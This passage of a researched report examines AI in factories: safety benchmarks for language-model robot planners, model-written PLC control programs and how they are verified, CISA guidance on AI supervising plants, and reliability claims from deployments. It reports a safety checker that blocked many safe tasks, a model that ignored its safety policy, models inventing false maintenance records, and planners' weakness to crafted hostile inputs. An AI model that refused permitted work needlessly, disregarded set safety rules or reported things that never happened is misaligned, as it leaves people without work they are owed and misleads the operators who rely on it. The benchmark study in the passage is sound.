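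4. Check that it is standing there.

Suppose a language model plans for a robot to move a can of solvent to a place where it will warm up. The can is light enough to carry, the route is clear and the space is large enough. The robot completes every step and correctly reports success. An hour later, the solvent has warmed up and its vapour may ignite.

VLM-DEWM's checks would not catch this, because they cover geometry, and a can of solvent may have the same shape as a can of water. Limits on speed, force and distance from people would not catch it either, since the robot moved slowly and nobody was near. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term semantic safety for common-sense constraints of this kind, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy. There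 are too many of these constraints to list them all.

An engineer can write some of these dangers as geometric rules. VLM-DEWM already attaches labels such as "fragile" to objects, so a developer could add a "flammable" label and a minimum distance from hot surfaces. That would keep the solvent away from those surfaces if the can were labeled correctly. The factory would still depend on the planner to recognize dangers that the engineer had not foreseen.

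The same accident could also begin with a worker saying "put the solvent next to the oven". The planner can recognize the danger from that request alone and refuse it. If the worker says "clear the bench", the planner has to find the danger in the scene, and its success at refusing dangerous requests is poor evidence that it can do this.

### Refusing a dangerous request

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang et al., 2024) tested nine planner designs on 750 household tasks in a simulator. The tasks included 300 short dangerous ones, such as breaking a vase, 300 safe ones of similar length, and 50 longer ones that each contained a hazard along the way. In one of the longer tasks, the robot had to cook a potato and then water a plant, turning the burner off within two steps of turning it on. The prompts for the short tasks gave no hint about safety. The table shows results for five of the designs, all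 using GPT-4.

| Planner | Short dangerous tasks refused | Short dangerous tasks carried out | Long tasks completed safely | Long tasks completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10% | 42% | 4% | 8% |
| ProgPrompt | 7% | 51% | 50% | 23% |
| Lota-Bench | 0% | 60% | 49% | 28% |
| KARMA | 0% | 47% | 70% | 11% |
| CoELA | 0% | 16% | 2% | 2% |

CoELA carried out few dangerous tasks, but mainly because it was bad at planning. Yin and colleagues separated incompetence from caution by comparing a planner's success rates on the safe and dangerous tasks it had not refused. If *θ* is its success rate on the safe tasks and *α* is the chance that it detects the danger, its expected success rate on the dangerous ones is *θ*(1 − *α*). They call the difference, *θα*, deliberate failure. For example, a hypothetical planner that completes 70% of the safe tasks and 50% of the dangerous ones has a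 deliberate failure rate of 20%. The method assumes that the two sets are equally difficult. In their results, poor planning prevented more dangerous tasks than refusal and deliberate failure combined.

This accidental protection shrinks as planners improve, and they are improving quickly. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a small set of robot tasks.

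The wording of a request strongly affected whether planners refused it. Yin and colleagues described each of 100 dangers in four ways, ranging from concrete ("placing eggs in the microwave and turning it on") to abstract ("causing harm to property"). ReAct refused 19% of the most concrete versions and 48% of the most abstract ones. LLM-Planner, another design, refused 10% and 63%. The planners were evidently better at detecting the word "harm" than at predicting that an ordinary action would cause it, and factory instructions are usually concrete.

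The language models in these tests are now old. *SafeMind* (2025) repeated SafeAgentBench with the later GPT-4o, and LLM-Planner's refusals of short dangerous tasks rose from zero to 37%. However, its refusals of the abstract requests fell from 31% to 13.3%, so differences in the set-up may matter as much as the model. *Inspect Robots* gave six models from 2026 four unsafe instructions on a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll in most trials. That is better than the 2024 planners did, but harming a doll is one of the easiest dangers to recognise from the words alone. Perlo and colleagues point out that robots that run on language models inherit those models' weakness to deliberately crafted inputs, so refusal rates for plain requests are little guide to how a robot would respond to hostile users.

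A second model that checks the plan can block too many safe tasks. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 inspect each step and stop the robot if the step seemed unsafe. GPT-4 blocked some dangerous tasks but also many safe ones, and its checks gave almost no benefit on long tasks.

### Noticing a danger that nobody mentioned

The long tasks in SafeAgentBench are more like the solvent example because the danger arises during ordinary work. ReAct refused more of the short dangerous tasks than any other planner but completed only 4% of the long ones safely, mostly because it failed to finish them. KARMA, which has a memory module, refused none of the short tasks and did best on the long ones. Yin and colleagues added features of other planners to ProgPrompt, including a reasoning step and a description of the scene. It then completed 84% of the long tasks safely, up from 50%, but refused abstract dangerous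 requests about as often as before.

The ASIMOV benchmarks measure whether a model can recognise a danger when a question directs it to look for one. In the first version, Sermanet and colleagues showed models a situation and asked whether an instruction was undesirable. In one example, a recycling robot must ignore a watching child and crush the rubbish. The best result, with a list of written rules in the prompt, was 84.3% agreement with the correct answers. The researchers had a model generate these rules from images and hospital injury reports, and they did better than rules written by people. Engineers can read and amend such rules, unlike a network's weights.

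For ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues turned US hospital reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short generated videos. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. Judging how a proposed action would change the risk was harder. The best score was 74%, compared with 38% for always answering "no change".

The written scenarios make the task easier than it would be in a factory. They state the relevant facts, such as a three-year-old with a pill in his mouth, whereas a camera image of a workshop contains hundreds of irrelevant objects. Recognition was worse on video, with an accuracy gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller gap, but this may be partly because Google's models generated the scenarios and videos. Jindal and colleagues also removed cases on which their human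 raters disagreed, so the scores leave out the most ambiguous dangers.

A planner also has to recognise the danger in time. Asked to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person walking at one metre per second to cover 75 centimetres. Smaller models respond faster and are easier to run on a robot, but they generally did worse. GPT-5 mini, for example, was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying injuries from text.

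Google DeepMind's successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the planner's decisions about using its tools. Parada says it measures whether a planner refuses unsafe calls to a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. Google DeepMind (2026) claims significant gains for Gemini Robotics ER 2 on several safety benchmarks, but the company was testing its own product. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of the available benchmarks, finds that tests of such decisions still do not include faults that occur at set times or disturbances while the robot is working. Existing tests of timely intervention also do not measure the full delay on a real robot, from the first sign of danger to the response.

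Tests that count actual harm give the most direct evidence. *LEASH* (2026) ran current models as robot planners with and without a software harness that includes a safety policy for the model to follow. In some tasks, the robot had to carry a drink around a laptop or keyboard, so the danger depended on the route it took. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two best models without the harness, caused harm in 11.23% of simulated runs. With the harness, it caused none, and its safe success rate rose slightly, from 78.99% to 80.80%. Unlike the GPT-4 filter in SafeAgentBench, the harness did not reduce the robot's useful work.

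The harness did not work equally well for every model. In simulation, Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the safety policy in some runs, and GPT-6 Luna still caused harm in 12.68% of runs. On a real robot with the harness, Grok 4.7 caused harm in 5 of 13 runs, while GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 caused none in 13 runs each. Thirteen runs are too few to show that a model rarely causes harm, because a planner that causes harm in one run out of five would have about a 5% chance of causing none in 13.

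## Can a language model safely write or supervise a plant's control program?

Engineers can check a generated PLC program before the plant starts, so its safety depends largely on how well they check it. They have much less time to check the decisions of a model that supervises a running plant.

A PLC runs in repeated cycles called scans. In each scan, it reads its inputs, runs the program and sets its outputs. If a scan takes 10 milliseconds and a guard opens just after the PLC has read its inputs, the program cannot respond until the next scan, nearly 10 milliseconds later. Variables can keep their values between scans, so pressing the same button can have different effects depending on what happened earlier.

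The standard IEC 61131-3 defines the usual programming languages for control programs. Some are graphical, such as ladder diagram, which resembles a circuit of relays, and function block diagram, in which engineers connect boxes with lines. Research on generated code has concentrated on Structured Text, which resembles Pascal.

### A motor that restarts by itself

Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a program that starts a motor with one button, stops it with another, and never runs it while the guard is open. The following code is invented, but a model could plausibly write it:

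```
PROGRAM MotorControl
VAR_INPUT   Start, Stop, GuardClosed : BOOL;   END_VAR
VAR_OUTPUT  Motor : BOOL;                      END_VAR
VAR         Run : BOOL;                        END_VAR

IF Start THEN Run := TRUE;  END_IF;
IF Stop  THEN Run := FALSE; END_IF;
Motor := Run AND GuardClosed;
END_PROGRAM
```

The program compiles because a compiler checks only syntax, names and data types, and these are correct. It also does what the engineer asked, since the last line switches the motor off whenever the guard is open. But opening the guard leaves `Run` at TRUE, so the motor restarts as soon as the guard closes. A worker who has just cleared a jam could start the machine by bumping the guard shut. In most factories, a separate safety function with its own PL or SIL would also cut the motor's power when the guard opens, so this program should not be the only protection.

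The program violates a property that the engineer did not state: if the motor was off after the previous scan and is on after this one, `Start` must be TRUE in this scan.

A model checker is software that tests such a property against every state a program can reach. Here it would begin with `Run` and `Motor` both FALSE and try all eight combinations of the three inputs. It would then do the same from each new state until no more appeared. This program can reach only three combinations of `Run` and `Motor`, so there are 24 cases to try, and exactly one of them breaks the rule. The checker then outputs the shortest sequence of events that leads there:

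| Scan | Start | Stop | GuardClosed | Run | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRUE | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE |
| 2 | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE |

In this sequence, the motor is off when somebody presses Start with the guard open. Nothing happens at first, but the motor starts when the guard closes. An engineer who tested only whether opening the guard stops the motor would miss this. Changing the second line to `IF Stop OR NOT GuardClosed THEN Run := FALSE; END_IF;` fixes the fault, and the checker would then find no violation.

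Real programs are much harder to check. A program with 100 on/off inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations in every scan. Practical tools use mathematical methods that cover many states at once, but they can still run out of time.

One such tool is PLCverif, which the particle physics laboratory CERN has used since 2019 and released as open source in 2020, according to *PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022). It translates PLC programs for existing model checkers and, as *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) explains, offers engineers ready-made patterns for stating requirements. Few plants had adopted such methods by 2021. *Towards establishing formal verification and inductive code synthesis in the PLC domain* (2021) attributes this partly to the gap between the computer science behind formal methods and the technical training of PLC programmers. Language models could narrow that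 gap by writing the formal properties as well as the code.

### From description to checked program

Most systems for generating PLC code combine a language model with conventional tools in a loop:

1. The model writes a program from a description in ordinary language.
2. A compiler checks it, and the model corrects any errors.
3. A model checker or a test run looks for wrong behaviour, and the model receives the result and repairs the program.
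4. The loop ends when the program passes or the system runs out of attempts.

LLM4PLC (2024) combined a compiler and a model checker in this way, with an engineer guiding the process. Agents4PLC (2024) divided the work among several language-model agents that retrieve documents, plan, write code, debug and verify.

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from Midea and the robot maker KUKA. The system also runs each program with test inputs. Any edit cancels all earlier test results, so the model cannot change a program after it has passed and deliver it without retesting.

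Two studies from October 2026 test what generated programs do when they run. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares each program's outputs with those of a hidden reference program after every scan. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects programs to simulated plants in which a gripper takes time to close and a part can be left behind.

| Study | Tasks | Code written by | Compiled | Behaved correctly | Source of the requirements |
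|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, single functions | 117 | SemaPLC, average of seven models | 99.2% | 72.6% met at least 80% of their formal properties | Agents4PLC's tasks, 53 of them revised after PLC engineers' audit |
| Tu and colleagues, parts of larger projects | 65 | SemaPLC, average of seven models | 89.4% | Average score of 52.2 out of 100 for matching a reference program | Descriptions of ten industrial plants from an earlier benchmark |
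| Chen and colleagues | 301 | Eight models without a pipeline, average | 84.9% | 74.6% matched the reference at every scan | Existing requirements or drafts made with a language model, which two PLC engineers reviewed |
| Kim and colleagues | 100 | GPT-5.5 without a pipeline | 98.2% passed a simpler check of syntax and signals | 62.7% of test cases completed the task | The researchers, using industrial project files; four practitioners reviewed them |

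The figures for correct behaviour are not comparable because each study counted something different. Only Tu and colleagues' figure for single functions comes from formal verification, and its threshold is low. A program with five properties counts as verified if it satisfies four, even if the fifth concerns the guard. The figure can also understate quality, because it counts properties as failures when the checker reached no conclusion. In a separate sample of SemaPLC's output, the checker reached no conclusion on any of the 174 properties of programs with timers. This is a serious gap because timers are common in plants.

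### Programs that compile and still fail

The compile rate is a poor indicator of whether a program will work. GPT-5.5's programs that passed Kim and colleagues' initial check failed the task, broke a safety constraint or did both in 37% of test cases.

A program can issue the right commands in the right order but fail because it doesn't check that they have taken effect, so comparing commands alone would not reveal the error. Kim and colleagues describe a program that commands a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper takes longer than usual, but still within its specified range, the lift rises without the part.

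Other errors last only a few scans. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a shift register, a row of four stored bits that all move along one place when a new bit arrives. The program copied the new bit into the first place, then the first place into the second, and so on, so the new bit filled all four places at once and turned 1111 into 0000 instead of 0111. Two scans later, a reset corrected the bits, so a test of only the final outputs would have missed the error. Across the 157 failures they examined, checking only the last scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34. A brief wrong output can matter in a plant because it may start a movement that does not reverse when the output returns to normal.

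Success also falls as tasks grow. In Chen and colleagues' tests of models without a pipeline, 87% of programs worked when the reference program had at most 20 lines, and 49% when it had more than 80. GPT-5.5 completed about 84% of Kim and colleagues' easy and medium cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment such as a shuttle. It broke a safety constraint in 65% of the hard cases about controlling movement and 32% of those about handling materials. These constraints forbid, for example, conflicting commands or operating a device without its interlock. The hard tasks also had far more signals than the easy ones, so shared equipment may not be the only reason for the drop.

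A program can complete its task and still break a safety constraint, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs did in 71 of the 758 cases they completed. Tests therefore need to check for dangerous events during the task as well as whether the program completes it. Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated plants with measurements from real equipment, so these rates cannot be used to predict accidents.

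### Do the pipelines help?

Researchers who test their own pipelines report clear gains. On the 117 single functions, the seven models Tu and colleagues tested produced verified programs 55.3% of the time on average, and 72.6% with SemaPLC's special skills and tools. Agents4PLC reached 63.9% with the same models, and LLM4PLC reached 30.2%. Chen and colleagues' CycleGen has a model write five versions of a program and picks the one that does best on tests the model wrote beforehand. This raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%.

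In tests by two other groups, SemaPLC did worse than the same language model used alone. Kim and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.5, and it completed 55.4% of cases, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.5 alone. None of the four pipelines they tried consistently improved results. Chen and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC with the older GPT-4o and got 45.9% of programs right, compared with 72.8% for GPT-4o alone. Both groups had to adapt the system to their own benchmarks and limit its attempts, so it may well do better in the environment it was designed for. But plant operators cannot assume that the published gains will carry over to their own equipment.

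Formal verification often fails to finish. In Kim and colleagues' version of Agents4PLC, it timed out on 69 of the 100 tasks. On the 11 tasks where the checker confirmed every property, the programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases and broke no safety constraint. Programs for the tasks that timed out did much worse, although the tasks that are easiest to verify may also be the easiest to program.

### Wrong and missing requirements

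A model checker can prove that a program satisfies a property, but not that the property is what the plant needs. If the engineer in the guard example had checked only that the motor never runs while the guard is open, the faulty program would have passed.

The repaired program has the same weakness. If the Start button jams or somebody tapes it down, `Start` is TRUE when the guard closes, so the motor restarts. This still satisfies the rule that the motor may start only when `Start` is TRUE. The engineer should have required a new press of the button after the guard has closed. Checking the program more thoroughly against the old rule would never reveal the missing requirement.

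Published benchmarks contain such mistakes too. PLC engineers who audited the 117 tasks from Agents4PLC for Tu and colleagues found defects in the checks for 43 of them. The corrections covered wrong constants, contradictions and properties that were true of any program, which a program can pass without doing anything right.

The risk increases when the same language model writes both the program and the properties. In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, a gripper had to release a part onto a receiver, and a sensor signal confirmed that the part had arrived. Agents4PLC's program waited for this signal before releasing the part, as if the signal meant that the receiver was ready. The generated properties contained the same error, and the program passed. In the simulated plant, the gripper held the part until the test ended. The checker missed the problem because it allowed every input to take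 any value at any time, including the sensor signal, which in the plant could arrive only after the release.

Here the shared mistake only stopped production. If a model made the same kind of mistake with a guard switch, treating "open" as "closed", the program could run the motor with the guard open and still pass its own checks. CycleGen has the model write its tests before the code and in a separate session, which prevents it from fitting the tests to a particular program. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the tests and the code can still share a misreading of the requirement. It is safer for an engineer who knows the machine to write the safety properties without seeing the generated code, and then to test the program on a simulated plant.

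### Coding assistants at work

Industrial companies are already using these tools. Siemens and the software company CODESYS offer AI assistants for their PLC programming environments, and KUKA has built SemaPLC into its own engineering software, iiQWorks. The companies behind SemaPLC claim it has reduced PLC development time by an average of 45% across several internal projects. Tu and colleagues, who include KUKA and Midea employees, do not say how many projects there were or how the saving was measured.

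They also quote an engineer who finished the programs for an urgent customer order in one day, but the code had not yet run at the customer's site when the engineer said this. Many of the errors described above would appear during commissioning, when engineers test the program on the real machine. An assistant that shortens the writing but lengthens the commissioning might save little time overall.

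Tu and colleagues mention no incident caused by generated code, but they do not report how many faults engineers found during commissioning or later operation, so their account is not evidence that the code is safe in use. An investigator can trace an accident to generated code only if the company has recorded which parts a model wrote and who approved them. SemaPLC's logs would help in part, because they link each test result to a particular version of the program.

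### Advising operators and changing set points

A language model that supervises a running plant can either advise its operators or act as an agent and change set points itself. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers both uses. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this voluntary guidance in December 2025 with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries. The guidance describes risks and precautions but reports no trial results, so it does not show how often a model's advice is wrong or how often operators notice.

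The paper states that language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions. One reason is that a model can invent plausible but false information, such as a valve inspection that never took place. Accuracy can also decline when the process changes. For example, a model that has learned how a tank behaves with one raw material may give poor advice after the plant switches supplier.

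Bad input can mislead both the model and the operator it advises. Suppose dirt on a temperature sensor makes a tank appear five degrees cooler than it is. The model recommends more heat, and the operator looks at the same low reading and agrees. Human approval adds little protection here because both judgements depend on the same sensor. CISA recommends training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a different sensor or what they can see and hear.

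Frequent false alarms may also lead operators to dismiss real ones. An adviser that assesses a plant once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.5% of its assessments would produce about seven false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once every ten days, operators would see around 72 false alarms for each real one. CISA advises plants to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur, because a low error rate can be misleading.

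Even a model whose advice is nearly always right can be dangerous, because operators who have approved hundreds of good recommendations have little reason to examine the next one closely. They may miss a warning sign that the model missed. CISA notes that heavy reliance on AI can also erode the skills people need to run equipment by hand.

When an agent changes set points itself, a problem can grow before anyone notices it. The PLC can limit the damage by restricting what it accepts. For a tank that must stay between 60 and 80 degrees, one line of Structured Text is enough:

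```
SetPoint := LIMIT(60.0, Proposed, 80.0);
```

This line prevents a set point of 200 degrees but not one of 79 degrees for a batch that spoils above 70. It also doesn't stop an agent from moving the set point up and down every few seconds and wearing out the heating valve. Engineers can add limits for particular batches and for the rate of change, but only for dangers they have foreseen.

CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. It says that language models typically run on a company's business network, potentially using data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machines. It prefers systems that send data out of the plant without giving the model permanent access back in, which also makes it harder for an attacker to reach the controls through the model. Plants should log the AI's decisions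 under its own identity and set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. Operators can take over only if they still know how to run the plant without the model, so they need regular practice while it is working well.

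## How reliable are these systems in working factories and warehouses?

Companies rarely publish how often their learned policies fail in regular use, but Siemens has described one disappointing trial in detail. Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) adapted Physical Intelligence's π0.5 to a packing job at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. They conclude in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* that the model's final success rates "did not meet expectations".

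### Packing bags in Erlangen

The robot had to take a transparent bag from a pile and put it into a cardboard box beside the product. The bag held a manual and a cable, and the robot then had to push it down far enough for the box to close flat.

To make conditions as favourable as they could, the engineers added light panels, fixed the bin and the box in place, and gave the two robot arms special fingertips for handling plastic bags. They left out two useful motions, shaking the bag to settle its contents and curling it to fit the space, because operators could not demonstrate either consistently by remote control. A VLA without memory also performs poorly on repetitive movements such as shaking. Instead, one arm lifted the bag to let gravity settle the contents, then put it in the box, and the other arm pressed it down.

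After recording about 900 practice demonstrations in a laboratory, the team spent roughly two weeks on the factory floor and recorded another 2,535, about ten hours of movement, in rounds of increasing difficulty. The first round (693 demonstrations) used a small pile of well-placed bags whose contents had already settled to one side. The second (199) added bags that the robot had to move before it could grasp them safely. The third (1,401) used dense piles of scrambled bags, as in production. The other 242 showed how to recover from mistakes such as picking up two bags at once. The team retrained the policy after each round and required at least 70% success before starting the next.

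In the three final trials, the robot emptied a bin of 30 bags, with one minute for each attempt. The bags' contents had already settled in the first trial, but the other two trials matched production conditions. Zhu and colleagues classified the failed attempts in those two trials, some of which involved more than one mistake. In 65% of the failed attempts, part of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, so the box would not have closed flat. The robot picked up several bags in 23%, did not push the bag fully into the box in 15%, and grasped it badly or not at all in 15%. Many failures began with a poor camera view, which more training would not necessarily fix.

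Zhu and colleagues do not state the final success rate, but their failure percentages allow a rough estimate. The figures for the two production-like trials include 23% and 7.7%, which match three and one out of thirteen. If each trial had thirteen failures, the robot packed about 17 of 30 bags correctly, or 57%. This is only an inference from rounded numbers. Twenty-six failures per trial would also fit, but only four successes seems unlikely for a policy that had passed the 70% threshold in easier rounds.

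In this trial, ten hours of demonstrations, fixed lighting and a fixed box were not enough to make a VLA ready for production. The trial doesn't rule out that a VLA could do this job, because two weeks is a short time and flexible, transparent bags are difficult for any robot.

### The companies' own figures

Companies that build robots or robot models report much better results. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* covers a humanoid's eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, in the United States. Generalist's *GEN-1* (2026) reports 99% success on selected tasks with the model of the same name. Physical Intelligence's *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026) includes accounts by two partners: Weave, whose robots fold laundry, and Ultra, whose robots pack online orders. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) gives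 the latest results from the carmaker's tests of humanoids in its own factory.

| Company | Task | Duration | Result | Definition of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure AI | Loading sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture | Over 1,250 hours | Over 90,000 parts loaded; no success rate | All three parts of a cycle loaded correctly |
| Generalist | Servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes, packing phones | Runs of 200, 200 and 100 repetitions without intervention | 99% on each task | Not stated |
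| Ultra | Packing customers' orders | One full shift | 96.4% autonomy | Not stated |
| Xiaomi, March 2026 | Placing nuts in a fastening station | Three hours | 90.2% | Not stated |
| Xiaomi, July 2026 | Same task | Not stated | 98% | Not stated |

Figure AI reports its robots' output but not their reliability. The company aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, with no human interventions, but it does not say how close it came. Assembly Magazine also presents these figures as goals. At the required 84 seconds per cycle, a ten-hour shift contains about 430 cycles, so a robot that only just reached 99% would make loading errors in about four of them. It would have to correct those errors itself to avoid human interventions.

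The totals also suggest that the robot spent much of its running time below the target pace. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, which over 1,250 hours averages 150 seconds per cycle. The robot may have been waiting for the rest of the line, so this average does not measure its own speed. It also had hardware failures, most often in the forearm, and Figure AI redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

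Generalist's average of 99% covers the three tasks in the table. The company's previous model averaged 64% on them, and a version without pretraining averaged 19%. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task, which matters to a factory that often changes products. But Generalist acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some uses would require more than 99%. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so its uninterrupted run of 200 boxes represents only about 40 minutes of folding.

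GEN-1 sometimes recovers from a mistake in a way that nobody demonstrated. For example, if it bumps a washer out of position while sorting car parts, it may put the washer down and grasp it again, or use its other hand. These recoveries help explain the long runs without intervention. Generalist also warns that a robot that improvises may do something its user does not want.

Xiaomi's robot takes nuts from a feeder and places them in a fixture, and the station then tightens them automatically (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). The nuts' inner splines make this harder, and the robot has to keep up with a line that allows 76 seconds per cycle. Xiaomi's president told CNBC that two humanoids completed about 90% of their assigned work in the March trial, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*.

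If each cycle was one attempt, there were about 142 attempts in three hours, and a success rate of 90.2% means about 14 of them failed. By July the rate was 98%, which Xiaomi describes as one percentage point below human workers. At those rates, the robots fail twice as often as people. They also reached 90% on two new tasks, sorting side panels for centre consoles and folding parts bins for return. Nobody outside Xiaomi has checked these figures. Christa notes in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* that the company has not disclosed how many cycles it counted, what it treated as an error, or whether people helped.

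### From attempts to hours

A success rate per attempt says little about a factory until it is combined with the number of attempts. The average time between failures is the length of one cycle divided by the failure rate. A robot that makes one attempt a minute and succeeds 99% of the time fails about every 100 minutes. At 99.9%, it fails about every 17 hours. If failures are independent, the figures for an eight-hour shift are as follows:

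| Success per attempt | Average time between failures | Failures per shift | Chance of a shift without failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 minutes | 24 | Practically zero |
| 98% | 50 minutes | 9.6 | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 100 minutes | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | About 17 hours | 0.5 | 62% |
| 99.99% | About 167 hours | 0.05 | 95% |

Failures add up across a production line. If ten stations each run one cycle a minute and succeed 99% of the time, a failure occurs somewhere on the line about every ten minutes. Whether this is tolerable depends on how each failure affects the line. The line may be able to reject a badly folded box and continue, but a part that jams a welding fixture stops everything behind it.

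Failures and interventions therefore need separate counts. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, describes a DYNA Robotics robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate. It failed on about five napkins, but nobody had to intervene. In three months of commercial work, DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels, and 99% passed the quality check, so about 2,000 were rejected. A laundry can cheaply fold those again.

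Laboratory success rates can also overstate reliability in a factory. In a typical laboratory trial, someone returns the objects to a suitable starting position after every attempt, whereas a factory robot starts each cycle with whatever the previous one left behind. A part that has slid into the corner of a bin may make the policy fail repeatedly, so real failures often come in clusters rather than independently as in the table.

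### One hour of continuous work

*Habilis-β* (Tommoro Robotics, 2026) uses a test closer to factory conditions. The robot repeats a task for an hour, and staff reset it only when it cannot continue or has exceeded a time limit. The mean time between interventions is the length of the run divided by the number of resets, so a robot reset 20 times in an hour scores three minutes. Tommoro also counts tasks completed per hour, because a robot could otherwise improve its score by working slowly.

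In the physical test, a two-armed humanoid picked one object from each of two bins and dropped both into a box moving past on a conveyor belt. The bins held over 100 randomly piled objects. Tommoro compared its own model, Habilis-β, with π0.5 and GR00T N1.5:

| Model | Training data | Tasks per hour | Mean time between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Ordinary demonstrations | 19 | 46.1 seconds | 19.6% |
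| π0.5 | Play and continuous cycles | 79 | 94.6 seconds | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Ordinary demonstrations | 33 | 53.7 seconds | 33.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Play and continuous cycles | 63 | 78.2 seconds | 57.7% |
| Habilis-β | Play and continuous cycles, with faster movements | 124 | 137.4 seconds | 82.7% |

The best model had a success rate of 82.7%, which is respectable for a laboratory robot. But it needed help about 26 times an hour, so a factory could not leave it to work alone.

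The training data made a large difference. Ordinary demonstrations stop when the robot succeeds, so they never show how to begin the next cycle in an untidy bin. Tommoro recorded the same job many times without a break and added "play" data, in which an operator moves objects around without a set task. With this training, π0.5 completed four times as many tasks and ran twice as long between interventions. Habilis-β completed about 1.6 times as many tasks as π0.5 with similar training data. Tommoro's headline figure of 6.5 times compares Habilis-β with π0.5 trained on ordinary demonstrations. Each physical result comes from a single hour on one task, and the company was testing its own product.

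In Tommoro's simulated tests, a higher success rate came with more frequent interventions. After the company sped up the parts of the demonstrations in which the arm moves through free space, Habilis-β completed 572.6 tasks an hour instead of 250.5, and its success rate rose slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%. But the mean time between interventions fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds, because the robot made many more attempts and so had more chances to fail. A factory that pays for each finished item might prefer the faster version, while a worker who looks after five robots might well prefer the slower one.

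The time limit also affects the score. Two of the simulated tasks had a 15-second limit and the third had a 30-second limit, so a robot that never succeeded would average 20 seconds between interventions. GR00T N1.5 with ordinary training averaged 20.4 seconds and completed 1.2 tasks an hour. Its score therefore mostly reflects the time limits, and would have been higher if Tommoro had waited longer before resetting the robot. So intervention times are comparable only between tests with the same rules.

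PhAIL, a public leaderboard, tests models from different developers under the same rules. A robot arm moves items from one bin to another, and the test operator does not know which model is controlling it. According to *Introducing PhAIL*, each of the first four models completed hundreds of runs on identical hardware. *The VLA Reality Check* reports that, as of April 2026, the best model moved items at 5% of the human rate and averaged about four minutes between human assists. That interval is longer than Habilis-β's on its conveyor task, but a very slow robot also has fewer chances to fail each minute.

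### The people who keep the robots going

Customers may see few errors because people correct them. Ultra's robots pack real orders in customers' warehouses, and its remote staff take over when the model has difficulty. This is a sensible way to run an imperfect system, and the corrections also supply training data, but a correctly packed order doesn't show that the model packed it without help.

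Ultra reports 96.4% autonomy over a full shift. If Ultra measures autonomy as a share of total time, as Weave does, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Those minutes could be one long breakdown or a hundred ten-second corrections. Frequent corrections would require someone to be available all day, though one person might be able to help several robots.

More data from the workplace can reduce this effort. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's laundry data in the pretraining of its π0.6 model, interventions per load fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. The partners wrote these accounts for Physical Intelligence's website, so they had little reason to dwell on problems.

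In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando, of Panasonic's research centre in Singapore, uses the term hidden human labour for work such as an engineer repeatedly restarting a robot or an operator rewriting instructions that the model misunderstood. Ando proposes that every study of a robot policy include a standard summary of its testing, with the number of attempts, the length of the test, the number and type of interventions, the setup time, and the conditions the test left out. The summary would also record how difficult each recovery was, because pressing a restart button takes much less skill than untangling two robot arms.

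Researchers could write "not measured" where they have no data, which would at least stop readers from assuming a good result. Ando's proposal is untested, and he suggests checking whether robots that do better on such measures later need fewer interventions. Even without that check, the proposal would make the companies' claims easier to judge. Of the companies in the first table, only Generalist gives both the number of attempts and the number of interventions, and only for the runs it chose to show.

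### Which tasks are ready for regular use?

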